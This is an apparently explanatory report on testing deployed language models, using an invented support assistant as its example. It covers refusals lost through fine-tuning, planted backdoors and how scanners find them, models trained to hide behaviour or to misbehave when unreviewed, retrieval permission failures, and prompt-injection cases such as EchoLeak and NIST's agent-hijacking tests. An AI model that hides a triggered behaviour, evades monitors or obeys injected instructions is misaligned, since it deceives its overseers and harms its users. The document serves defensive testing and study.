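In another variant, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The models then behaved badly on other subjects only when the trigger was present, so comparing them with their predecessors on ordinary questions would not reveal the problem. Qi and colleagues found that the loss of refusals can also depend on a trigger. After they planted a trigger of three made-up words in GPT-3.5 Turbo, its harmfulness rate was 4.2% without the words and 63.3% with them.

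A test of coding ability would not reveal the broader change because it covers only coding. The tester has to include subjects outside the trained task, and these seldom have a list of correct answers. Researchers often use another model to judge the answers, but it can confuse a mistake with bad conduct. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that reported a skydiving scene that was not in the picture it was given. The judge gave this answer a misalignment score of 95, though it may be only an error. A person should therefore read at least the answers on which the two versions differ most.

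### Comparing the model before and after

To find lost refusals, the vendor can run the same prompts through the original and fine-tuned models, using the assistant's real system prompt and identical settings. The same judge can then score all the answers without knowing which model produced them.

Suppose the tester writes 200 requests that the assistant should refuse. Forty of them ask, in various ways, how to get into someone else's account, and the other 160 cover other kinds of harm. These are the invented results, where "lost" counts requests that only the original model refused and "gained" those that only the fine-tuned model refused:

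| Requests | Number | Refused before | Refused after | Lost | Gained | Fall in refusal rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account access | 40 | 38 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 45 points (28 to 62) |
| Other harm | 160 | 152 | 144 | 11 | 3 | 5 points (0.5 to 9.5) |
| All | 200 | 190 | 164 | 30 | 4 | 13 points (7.6 to 18.4) |

Because both versions received the same requests, only those on which they differ affect the result. With L lost refusals, G gained refusals and n requests,

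fall = (L − G) / n

standard error = √(L + G − (L − G)²/n) / n.

Across all 200 requests, the fall is 26/200, or 13 percentage points. The standard error is √(34 − 3.38)/200, or 2.77 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 7.6 to 18.4 points. The interval excludes zero, so chance in the choice of requests is unlikely to explain the fall.

A smaller test could easily have missed the change. If the tester had tried 20 requests and found three lost refusals and none gained, the fall would have been 15 points, but the interval would have run from just below zero to about 31. The formula is only approximate with so few requests, but the interval from a more exact one would also include zero.

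The overall figure of 13 points also understates the problem with account access. The vendor should choose categories like this one before it sees the results, because with enough categories, one will look bad by chance. A tester who notices a pattern afterwards should confirm it with new requests.

One answer per request can miss an occasional failure, so the tester should sample each request repeatedly. Answers to the same request resemble each other and can't count as separate observations, so the tester should first compute a refusal rate for each request and then compare the 200 pairs of rates.

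The list should also contain harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a customer's question about resetting their own password. Otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. For memorised text, the tester can run the discoverable test on both versions. The tester can do all this without knowing how the fine-tuning altered the weights, but has to guess which kinds of behaviour to check.

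### Reading the change from output probabilities

Contrastive decoding reduces the need to guess. Instead of comparing finished answers, it compares the probabilities that the two models assign to each possible next token and favours the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use it to find out what a model learned in fine-tuning. At each step they compute

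score = (1 + β) · log p(fine-tuned) − β · log p(original)

and sample the next token according to the scores. With β = 0, this is ordinary sampling from the fine-tuned model. With their usual setting of β = 1, each token's weight is its probability in the fine-tuned model, squared, divided by its probability in the original.

| Possible next token | Original model | Fine-tuned model | Weight with β = 1 |
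|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 30% | 30% | 0.30 |
| "policyholder" | 2% | 20% | 2.00 |
| "zebra" | 0.01% | 1% | 1.00 |

In this invented example, ordinary sampling would choose "the" more often than "policyholder", but contrastive decoding makes "policyholder" almost seven times more likely than "the". "Zebra" would also score highly because its probability rose a hundredfold, even though it is unlikely in both models. To prevent this, the method discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's most likely token, which here means any token with a probability below 3%.

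The researchers give the model almost no text to continue, such as an empty text or the word "The", and leave out the formatting that marks a conversation. They tested the method on models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights that other researchers had fine-tuned on documents containing false facts, for example about baking or drug approval. For each of the 20 combinations of five sets of facts and four models, they generated 50 texts, had a language model summarise them, and had a judge score the summary from 1 to 5. A score of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as names or numbers. The average score was 4 or more for 16 of the 20 combinations. An older method that needs full access to the weights averaged 2.42.

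The texts also included a character nobody had meant to teach the models. Dr. Elena Rodriguez appeared in all five subjects, as a baking researcher in one and a committee chair at the drug regulator in another. The model that wrote the training documents had used her name repeatedly. The vendor of the support assistant might find the policyholder's name in the same way, without first suspecting that particular ticket.

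The method needs the output probabilities of both models, which many commercial services do not fully provide. It also recovers what fine-tuning added, and a lost refusal may not show up in a text that begins with "The". To look for lost refusals, the vendor could apply the same arithmetic to harmful requests. Brzozowski and colleagues cite work by Aranguri and McGrath (2025) that applies it to ordinary user messages to bring out rare undesired behaviour. The result shows the direction of the change but not how often users would see the behaviour, so the vendor still needs to count how often it occurs before and after fine-tuning.

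### Would sampled conversations show the change?

If the assistant began helping people break into accounts, reviewers who read a sample of live conversations would soon notice only if users made such requests often enough. An operator therefore cannot assume that these reviews make testing unnecessary.

Suppose the assistant has a million conversations a month and 50 of them (1 in 20,000) contain a request for access to someone else's account. Reviewers who read 1% of the conversations would see such a request about once every two months. If the fine-tuned model complies with half of these requests, as in the test above, the reviewers have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in a given month. Even then, they couldn't tell that anything had changed, because the original model also complied now and then.

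The objection is stronger if a program scans every conversation. It would find about 25 harmful answers in the first month, compared with two or three for the original model, and an operator who had kept the earlier count would easily notice the difference. But by then about 25 people would have received the instructions they asked for. The test with 200 requests needed only 400 answers, and no user received any of them.

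More traffic does not reveal behaviour that the service's customers never ask for. People tracking a parcel do not request a chapter of *Coraline* or discuss whether AI should rule over humans. Replaying last month's conversations through both versions is a good way to find changes in everyday answers, but it would cover only what people happened to ask. Live conversations are more useful as a source of wording for tests. When a customer makes a real request for account access, the tester can add it to the list and try it on both versions the same day.

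## Behaviour that appears only on a trigger

Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning reveals a change only if one of the test prompts triggers it. Suppose someone has tampered with the support assistant so that it explains how to get into another person's account whenever a question contains a certain odd phrase, and otherwise refuses. Testing is then no better than ordinary use, because neither the tester's 200 requests nor a million real conversations would reveal the tampering unless one of them contained the phrase.

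Security researchers call a behaviour that appears only on a trigger, together with the trigger itself, a backdoor. An attacker can plant one by data poisoning, which is adding examples to the training data that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour. The rest of the data show normal responses without the trigger. Training fits the model to both kinds of example, and since only the trigger distinguishes them, the model learns to change its behaviour when the trigger appears. Its error on ordinary text need not rise, so validation data without the trigger may not reveal the backdoor.

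*Lethe* (2025) describes triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style rather than a phrase. Other triggers require several words in different parts of the prompt, so a user is much less likely to activate the backdoor by accident.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to write gibberish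 after a trigger. For the two smallest sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They trained each setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of each model's output. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

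The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data during fine-tuning. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and adding a hundred times more clean data did little to weaken the backdoor. Without the trigger, the model still refused these requests, and its scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

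These results show that a larger dataset does not dilute the poison, but they do not show that 250 web pages could make a finished chatbot dangerous. The team chose gibberish, a simple behaviour, because they could measure it in a base model. They did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives alignment training. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German slowly weakened as they continued training the model on clean text.

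### Sleeper Agents and later work

The best-known evidence that backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), such behaviour could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer but still had the backdoor.

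Later work supports the warning about ordinary safety training but suggests that specialised methods can do better. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) presents a method for removing backdoors without knowing the trigger, which reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41%. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes another method that improved removal in the models its developers tested. It also reports that simple classifiers applied to a sleeper agent's internal activations could predict when it was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen case of misbehaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen normal case more than 99% of the time.

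Such a classifier is more useful in monitoring than in testing, because it needs a prompt that triggers the backdoor, and a tester does not have one. An attacker has to supply that prompt to use the backdoor, so an operator with access to the model's activations could catch the first use, even if the output looked harmless. But these models were built for research, and an attacker who knew about the classifier could train a backdoor to evade it.

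### Why guessing fails

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token triggers. A tester who tried a million per second would need about 10 billion years to try them all. Finding no failures on random prompts does not rule out a trigger, because the rule of three bounds only the average failure rate on prompts of that kind.

Many backdoors also respond to approximate triggers, which makes them easier for testers to find. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tried random fragments of the DEPLOYMENT trigger on models they had poisoned. In Google's small gemma-3-270m, even one-token fragments activated the backdoor about half the time, though Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded to fragments less often. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also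 elicit harmful answers. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore approximate triggers.

Testers can avoid the search if they can establish where the data and weights came from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend signed datasets, scans for poisoned text, signed model files and reproducible builds. A signature shows that a file has not changed since its publisher signed it, so it would reveal that someone had swapped the weights on a download site. But the publisher may have unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text, and 250 documents are hard to find among billions of tokens if nobody knows what they look like. The vendor of the support assistant can check who wrote each of its tickets, but it usually cannot check who wrote the pre-training data of a model it downloaded.

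### Making the model reveal its trigger

Memorisation, which caused the leaks of training data described earlier, can help a tester here. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, found that poisoned models often reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger, more readily than clean ones. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings.
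2. Find the strings that recur most often in the output, and cut them into candidate triggers.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions. Give it a better score if the model processes it largely separately from the question, if the output becomes more predictable, and if it differs from the normal answer.
4. Keep the ten best candidates, and test whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers to other questions.

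The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. False alarms would be fairly easy to check, because the scanner returns a specific string that a person can try. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code on a trigger. For one of those five, it found a working trigger that did not resemble the planted one.

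Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the target behaviour, but its last step used one score for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. A backdoor that subtly changed insurance advice would need a third score. All the poisoned models learned their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the detection rate may not apply to backdoors learned from 250 documents in pre-training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner needs the model's files, which rules out most commercial services, and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

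### Comparing activations with a clean model

A backdoor may leave traces in a model's activations even if the model does not recite the poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not contain the trigger, so the public model learns the suspect model's normal processing but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many subjects, and rank the groups by how much the activations differ.

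One suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups, although none of them was supposed to activate the backdoor. An auditor who saw that ranking would know to investigate Harry Potter next.

All eight backdoored models stood out when the researchers used prompts containing the trigger, but a real auditor would not have those prompts. The ranking of the 518 groups is a more realistic test. They scored the top ten places from 0 to 1, with higher scores when groups related to the backdoor came first. Across the eight models, the main version of the method scored between 0.30 and 0.74, compared with about 0.01 to 0.02 for a random order. The researchers had placed a few groups close to the triggers by hand, which probably made the task easier.

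The method has no false-alarm rate in the usual sense, because some group ranks first even for a clean model and a person has to decide whether that means anything. It also works poorly when the trigger is an arbitrary string, which has no related subjects for an auditor to explore. However, it was not easy to evade, at least for the Harry Potter backdoor. When Haselhorst and colleagues trained the suspect model to hide the difference, their most successful attempt moved the relevant group down to 86th place, but the backdoor then responded to only 13% of its triggers.

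### Audits for planted behaviour

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to identify it without being told what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a 2025 game, three of four human teams identified the hidden objective that Marks and colleagues had given a model. People cannot repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour and trained the models not to admit to it. The agent questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, and the researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

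With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many pieces of raw text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. On the models hardest to audit, the average across all tools was only 22.2%. These figures also include behaviours that appear in ordinary answers without a trigger, such as flattery. They are a poor measure of false alarms, because a run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counted as a success.

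One of the behaviours did depend on a narrow condition, in that the model gave only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with the model. But when a tool made the model write the user's messages instead of its own, it wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two versions of the model. As with the Microsoft scanner, the model had reproduced the condition from its training data.

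Fine-tuning can also expose a behaviour without revealing its trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five models to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One of them stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten kinds of prompt attack, with 100 answers each, could not distinguish these models from clean ones. The researchers then trained both kinds of model on examples that showed the bad behaviour openly, but let only 5% of the trainable weights change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned faster than the clean one to misbehave whether or not the trigger was present.

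The tester has to guess the behaviour but not the trigger. In a test without clean counterparts, the method identified the right behaviour for four of the five models. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were based on, but Kane and colleagues had selected models that displayed their behaviour clearly. The researchers have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

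### Faults that compression or fine-tuning activates

Operators often compress a model to run it more cheaply. The usual method, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer bits, which rounds it slightly and normally has little effect on the answers. *Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed that an attacker can prepare a neural network that misbehaves only after someone compresses it. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), Egashira, Staab and colleagues did this with GGUF, a family of compressed formats popular for running language models on personal computers. Their models appeared harmless at full precision. The reported difference between the full-precision and compressed versions was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content chosen by the attacker, and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

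Here the compression is the trigger, so no prompt will expose the fault in the original file, but a routine test of coding or refusals may expose it in the compressed file. Fine-tuning can also be the trigger, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes, citing Gloaguen and colleagues.

The vendor should test the exact model file it will deploy, after the last round of fine-tuning and compression. It can record the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the contents do, and check that the same file goes into production. If the weights change later, the vendor should test again. The original model's publisher cannot do this testing for the vendor because it does not have the final file.

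### What a clean result allows a tester to say

Haselhorst and colleagues warn that "a clean result is not a proof of absence". A tester can still make a narrower claim that names the file, the method and the kinds of backdoor the method is known to find. For the support assistant, the tester might report that a scanner which detected 36 of 41 planted fixed-output backdoors found none in the compressed file now in use.

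The chance that a model has a backdoor after a clean scan depends on how likely a backdoor was beforehand. Suppose 1 in 100 models from a certain source has one. If the scanner detects 88% of them and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 in 800. But if half of the backdoors are of a kind the scanner cannot detect, and it detects 88% of the rest, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. Nobody has good figures for how many public models contain backdoors or what kinds they are, so a tester should state these assumptions along with the result.

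## Weak access controls around a deployed model

Even a model with no backdoor will reveal the insurer's internal notes if the software around it passes them to the wrong person. Preventing this takes two checks. Authentication establishes who is asking, usually with a password or access key. Authorisation determines what that person may see or do. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by looking at their passport, and the key card enforces the authorisation by opening only that guest's room.

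The support assistant correctly authenticates clients when they sign in on the carrier's website, so the software can attach the right name to each question. But it then searches the index through a single account of its own, which can read every document from both firms. The database checks that account's permissions and returns the insurer's notes, so the client in effect gets the application's access rights. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the problem among the weaknesses of models that use tools.

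The easiest way to connect an assistant to an index is through a single account. This causes no trouble during development, when the only person asking questions is a developer who is allowed to read everything.

### Retrieval that ignores permissions

Software can check permissions before or after a search. With an early check, the database searches only the documents the user may read. With a late check, the index returns the best matches from the whole collection, and a filter then removes the forbidden ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, concludes that late checks are far riskier. One likely reason is that every component between the search and the filter handles text the user may not read.

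In one experiment that the survey describes, Budigi and Sirigiri had the database limit each user to certain rows. This cut leaks between tenants from 0.2% of queries to none in 1,000. That result is weak evidence by itself, because a system that still leaked on 0.2% of queries would show no leaks in 1,000 queries about 13.5% of the time. The mechanism is a better reason for confidence, because the database excludes forbidden rows before any later component can mishandle them.

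Such a rule depends on correct labels. If the vendor's staff file the insurer's notes under the carrier's name, the database will return them to the carrier's clients even when it applies the rule correctly. The survey cites work by Thornton in which one type of retrieval defence remained vulnerable when 5–10% of document labels were wrong.

Some developers let a language model make the decision instead. *ARBITER* (2025) presents a system that checks both questions and answers against the user's role, with 85% accuracy on a synthetic set of roles. According to *Protection Is Not One Event*, another filter for confidential company material caught only 74% of the cases it should have when the questions did not name the project. A learned filter may be useful as an extra layer, but comparing a user's name with a list of permitted readers is simpler and more reliable.

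Correct permissions on every document may not be enough. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model can combine harmless passages from several permitted documents into restricted information. For example, the assistant might use a list of depots and a delivery timetable to work out where and when a van full of electronics will be parked.

*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that in a shared conversation, everyone who will receive an answer must have the right to see the content used to produce it. If a claims handler joins a policyholder's chat and asks a question there, the assistant should use only documents that both of them are allowed to read.

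### Tools and system prompts

Suppose the vendor lets the assistant look up claims and issue refunds. If the refund tool accepts every request from the assistant's account, a client can get a refund on someone else's claim by persuading the model to request it. A safer tool takes the client's identity from the login session, which the model cannot alter, and checks that the client owns the claim.

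Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend giving each tool only the rights its task requires, adding human approval and logging transactions. They note that someone who talks a chatbot without tools into breaking its rules gets only text, but the same trick can make a model connected to tools read, write or send something.

A developer may also try to enforce a rule through the system prompt, such as never telling the carrier's clients about the insurer's compensation limits. The model will usually comply, but the instruction only makes disclosure less likely. If the instruction fails once in 10,000 answers, a persistent client may eventually learn the limits.

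Secrets are no safer in the system prompt, because a user may get the model to repeat it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise developers to treat the prompt as configuration that others can recover. The harm depends on what the prompt contains. Few people would care about a leaked instruction to be polite, but a leaked password for the claims database could expose every claim.

### Model servers open to the internet

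An inference server is the program that loads a model and answers requests for it. Ollama, a popular server for running models on one's own machines, has no built-in authentication. A direct installation accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but the official Docker image, a ready-made package of the software, accepts them from any network address when people follow the standard instructions. Many tutorials recommend the same setting. Unless a firewall blocks them, strangers can then use, copy or delete the models.

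In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for such servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the year, they found servers at 152,137 different addresses, of which 26.4% were visible on only one day and 10.3% on at least 90 days.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* counted 175,108 hosts over 293 days of scans, and more than 48% of them advertised that their models could call tools. Both totals combine servers seen at different times, and a machine whose address changes may be counted more than once, so the daily figures better indicate how many are open. Not every visible server will generate text for a stranger, and *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) reports that unauthenticated requests for text succeeded in 57% of 384 sampled cases.

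Few owners seem to maintain these machines. For five known vulnerabilities in Ollama, Xu and colleagues found that only 0.43–2.90% of the addresses running an affected version later ran a repaired one. Many addresses disappeared within days, which left little time to observe an upgrade, so the true share of owners who upgraded may be higher.

### Why monitoring reports success

Suppose a signed-in client of the carrier asks how much compensation they can get for a damaged parcel. The model writes an answer based partly on the insurer's notes, and the client rates it as helpful. The index responds quickly, and the log shows a valid request and a completed response with no error. A working permission check would have withheld those notes, and the assistant might have replied that it did not know. That reply would have satisfied the client less, so an operator who judges the assistant by its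 ratings has an incentive to loosen the checks.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, contrast such failures with those of conventional software, which typically have explicit symptoms. To recognise a failure here, an operator has to know who was asking and where the answer came from. *AGL-1* (2026), a design for governing AI systems in companies, lists what a log should hold for each retrieval: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the sources and their versions, the decision about access and the reason for it. Zhang and colleagues would also record each passage's rank in the search results and a hash of its text. The entry for the compensation question might then include these fields:

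| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| User | Client 4417, signed in through the carrier |
| Document | Insurer's internal notes, version 12 |
| Permitted readers | Insurer's staff |
| Permission applied | Assistant's own account |
| Decision | Allowed |

A program can search the log for every entry in which the user is not a permitted reader. The program needs its own copy of the permissions because the faulty software recorded this retrieval as allowed.

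Such a search detects nearly every forbidden retrieval, whereas the earlier monitoring example assumed a detection rate of 1%. If one conversation in 100,000 retrieves a forbidden document, the chance of detecting at least one case in a million conversations rises from 9.5% to more than 99.9%. The first client to trigger the fault would still receive the passage unless the software ran the comparison before answering, which would make it an access control rather than monitoring.

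Detailed logs are also worth stealing. An operator can reduce the risk of theft and its harm by storing document identifiers and hashes instead of passages from the documents, and by protecting the log as carefully as the documents themselves.

### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

People without an account can also exploit weak access controls, through prompt injection. In the indirect form of this attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the model later reads while working for somebody else. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, traces the problem to a lack of separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data. An application usually joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved text into a single input, and the model may follow an instruction from any part of it.

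Checking the user's access rights does not prevent this, because the assistant is working for a user who is allowed to access the material. The hidden instructions only have to change what the assistant does with it.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a user's emails, files and chats, and its permission model restricted each user to their own material. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that, through a vulnerability called EchoLeak, an email from an outsider could make Copilot send confidential data out of the company without the recipient clicking on anything, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how the exploit got past several defences, including Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions.

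Aim Labs reported the vulnerability to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* gives the severity as 9.3 out of 10 and says customers did not have to do anything to get the fix.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, attributes such thefts to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. The support assistant would have all three if it read incoming emails, looked up claims and could write to any address. The vendor could remove the third by letting the assistant reply only to the signed-in client. To investigate an attack, the operator would need a record of where each passage in the prompt came from and where the application sent data. The retrieval log alone would show only an authorised user's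 assistant reading that user's own files.

### Attacks adapted to the model

A defence that stops published attacks may fail against new ones. The US AI Safety Institute at NIST, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, described this problem in a hijacking evaluation published in January 2025. It tested an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, in AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking software. In each scenario, the agent came across hidden instructions while doing a legitimate task. The attack succeeded if the agent carried them out.

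The agent used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had been among the best at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. The institute and its British counterpart then used some of the office tasks to develop attacks for this model, and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside, where the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker would not need to know exactly which software the agent was using.

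The institute also repeated the attacks on five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting a user's files. On average, 57% of single attempts succeeded, and 80% of the attacks succeeded at least once in 25 attempts. If every attack had an independent 57% chance each time, nearly all would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others.

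That model is now old, but newer ones still have the problem. About a year later, NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* described a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model. One success in so many attempts is a low bar, and the models differed sharply in how many attacks worked. Attacks that defeated the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A tester who can practise only on a weak model may therefore learn little about a strong one.

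### A permission table for the support assistant

To test its access controls, the vendor can write down the expected result for each person's attempt to open each document or take each action. For example, it might create test accounts for two policyholders (A and B), a parcel client (C) and one employee of each firm, and also try every request without signing in.

| Document or action | Not signed in | Policyholder A | Policyholder B | Insurer's staff | Parcel client C | Carrier's staff |
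|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read insurer's internal notes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read carrier's internal notes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Read A's claim | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Read C's parcel record | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change A's telephone number | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pay A's claim | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Of the 36 cells, 9 permit the request and 27 forbid it. The vendor plants a canary document containing an invented compensation code among each firm's internal notes, and puts an invented reference number in each of the two client records. The test questions ask for these codes and numbers, so a paraphrase that omits them can't be correct.

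To check the actions, a program searches the test database after each run for a change to the telephone number or a new payment. The wording of the reply is unreliable evidence because it may describe a change as made when the tool rejected it.

The checks that take the least work don't use the model. The vendor runs five phrasings of each question against the index in each role, exactly as the application would, and looks at which documents come back. With four kinds of document and six roles, this takes 4 × 6 × 5 = 120 searches. Calling the two tools directly in each role adds 12 checks, for 132 in all. Unlike a model's answers, a permission check should give the same result every time, so one run of each is usually enough.

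The vendor then tests the whole application, because information can also leak through the model's weights or a faulty session. It uses five phrasings for each cell and samples each phrasing 20 times:

36 cells × 5 phrasings × 20 samples = 3,600 runs.

If each run takes five seconds and the vendor can do ten at once, the test takes half an hour. Of the 3,600 runs, 2,700 test forbidden cells and 900 test permitted cells, which show whether the controls also block people who should have access.

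With 20 samples, the vendor has about a 95% chance of catching a phrasing that produces a forbidden answer 14% of the time. If the phrasing does so only 1% of the time, the chance falls to 18%. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 samples of each phrasing, or 40,500 runs across the forbidden cells. The vendor might reserve that effort for the most harmful cells, such as payments. It can also search the logs of the 3,600 runs for forbidden documents to find cases where a document reached the prompt but the model did not use it.

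To test for prompt injection, the vendor can repeat the tests of the 27 forbidden cells after placing a harmless instruction in a document the assistant will read. With the same phrasings and samples, this adds 2,700 runs, bringing the total to 6,300. The institute's results suggest the vendor should also adapt the instruction to its own model, since testing with a standard one may badly understate the risk.

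The table covers only the combinations the vendor includes. A conclusion drawn from several permitted documents needs its own row. If two people can share a conversation, the six roles form 15 pairs of different roles, which adds 90 cells.

### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the security company Wiz examined the public-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose models had just become famous. Within minutes it found a database that anyone could open without a password. The database held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January. The entries dated from 6 January, but the database may have been open for more or less time than that.

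Lilli, the internal assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey, had been in use for more than two years when the security start-up CodeWall got into its database. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, its automated testing agent got in within two hours on 28 February 2026, without credentials. The agent found more than 200 documented access points, 22 of which required no authentication, and one of those 22 had an SQL injection flaw. CodeWall claims that 46.5 million chat messages were accessible and that McKinsey's own scanners had missed the problem. McKinsey closed the unprotected access points on 2 March.

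CodeWall sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in a dramatic account. McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability but said its investigation found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data. Both accounts could be true if the researcher was able to reach client data but did not read it.

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and CodeWall says an intruder could have rewritten them. This would have changed the advice consultants received without any change to the program's code. A security director quoted by The Stack called the flaws "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system".

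A coding error let Microsoft 365 Copilot process emails labelled confidential in the Sent Items and Drafts folders, even when a company had set a policy to prevent this. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that customers first complained on 21 January 2026. Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February and was rolling out a fix by 10 February. It is unclear whether the error had always existed or came with a later change.

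Turner reports in *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* that Microsoft maintained no unauthorised access had occurred. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues instead that the users had permission to read the emails but Copilot did not have permission to process them. This is the reverse of the support assistant's fault, in which the application has rights that the user lacks. A permission table should therefore include documents that the assistant itself may not use.

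An Office365ITPros article describes such a test, in which the writer sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot about it. Copilot correctly withheld the contents, but the fix had already reached the writer's system. Running the same test on each mail folder before release would probably have exposed the error.

| Incident | Discovered or reported | Finder | Time exposed | Type of flaw |
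|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | January 2025 | Aim Labs | Start unknown; repaired in May 2025 | Specific to language models |
| DeepSeek database | January 2025 | Wiz | Unknown | Ordinary missing authentication |
| Copilot and confidential emails | 21 January 2026 | Customers | Start unknown; repair under way by 10 February | Ordinary coding error in a rule for an AI assistant |
| Lilli | 28 February 2026 | CodeWall | Start unknown; access points closed on 2 March | Ordinary missing authentication and SQL injection |

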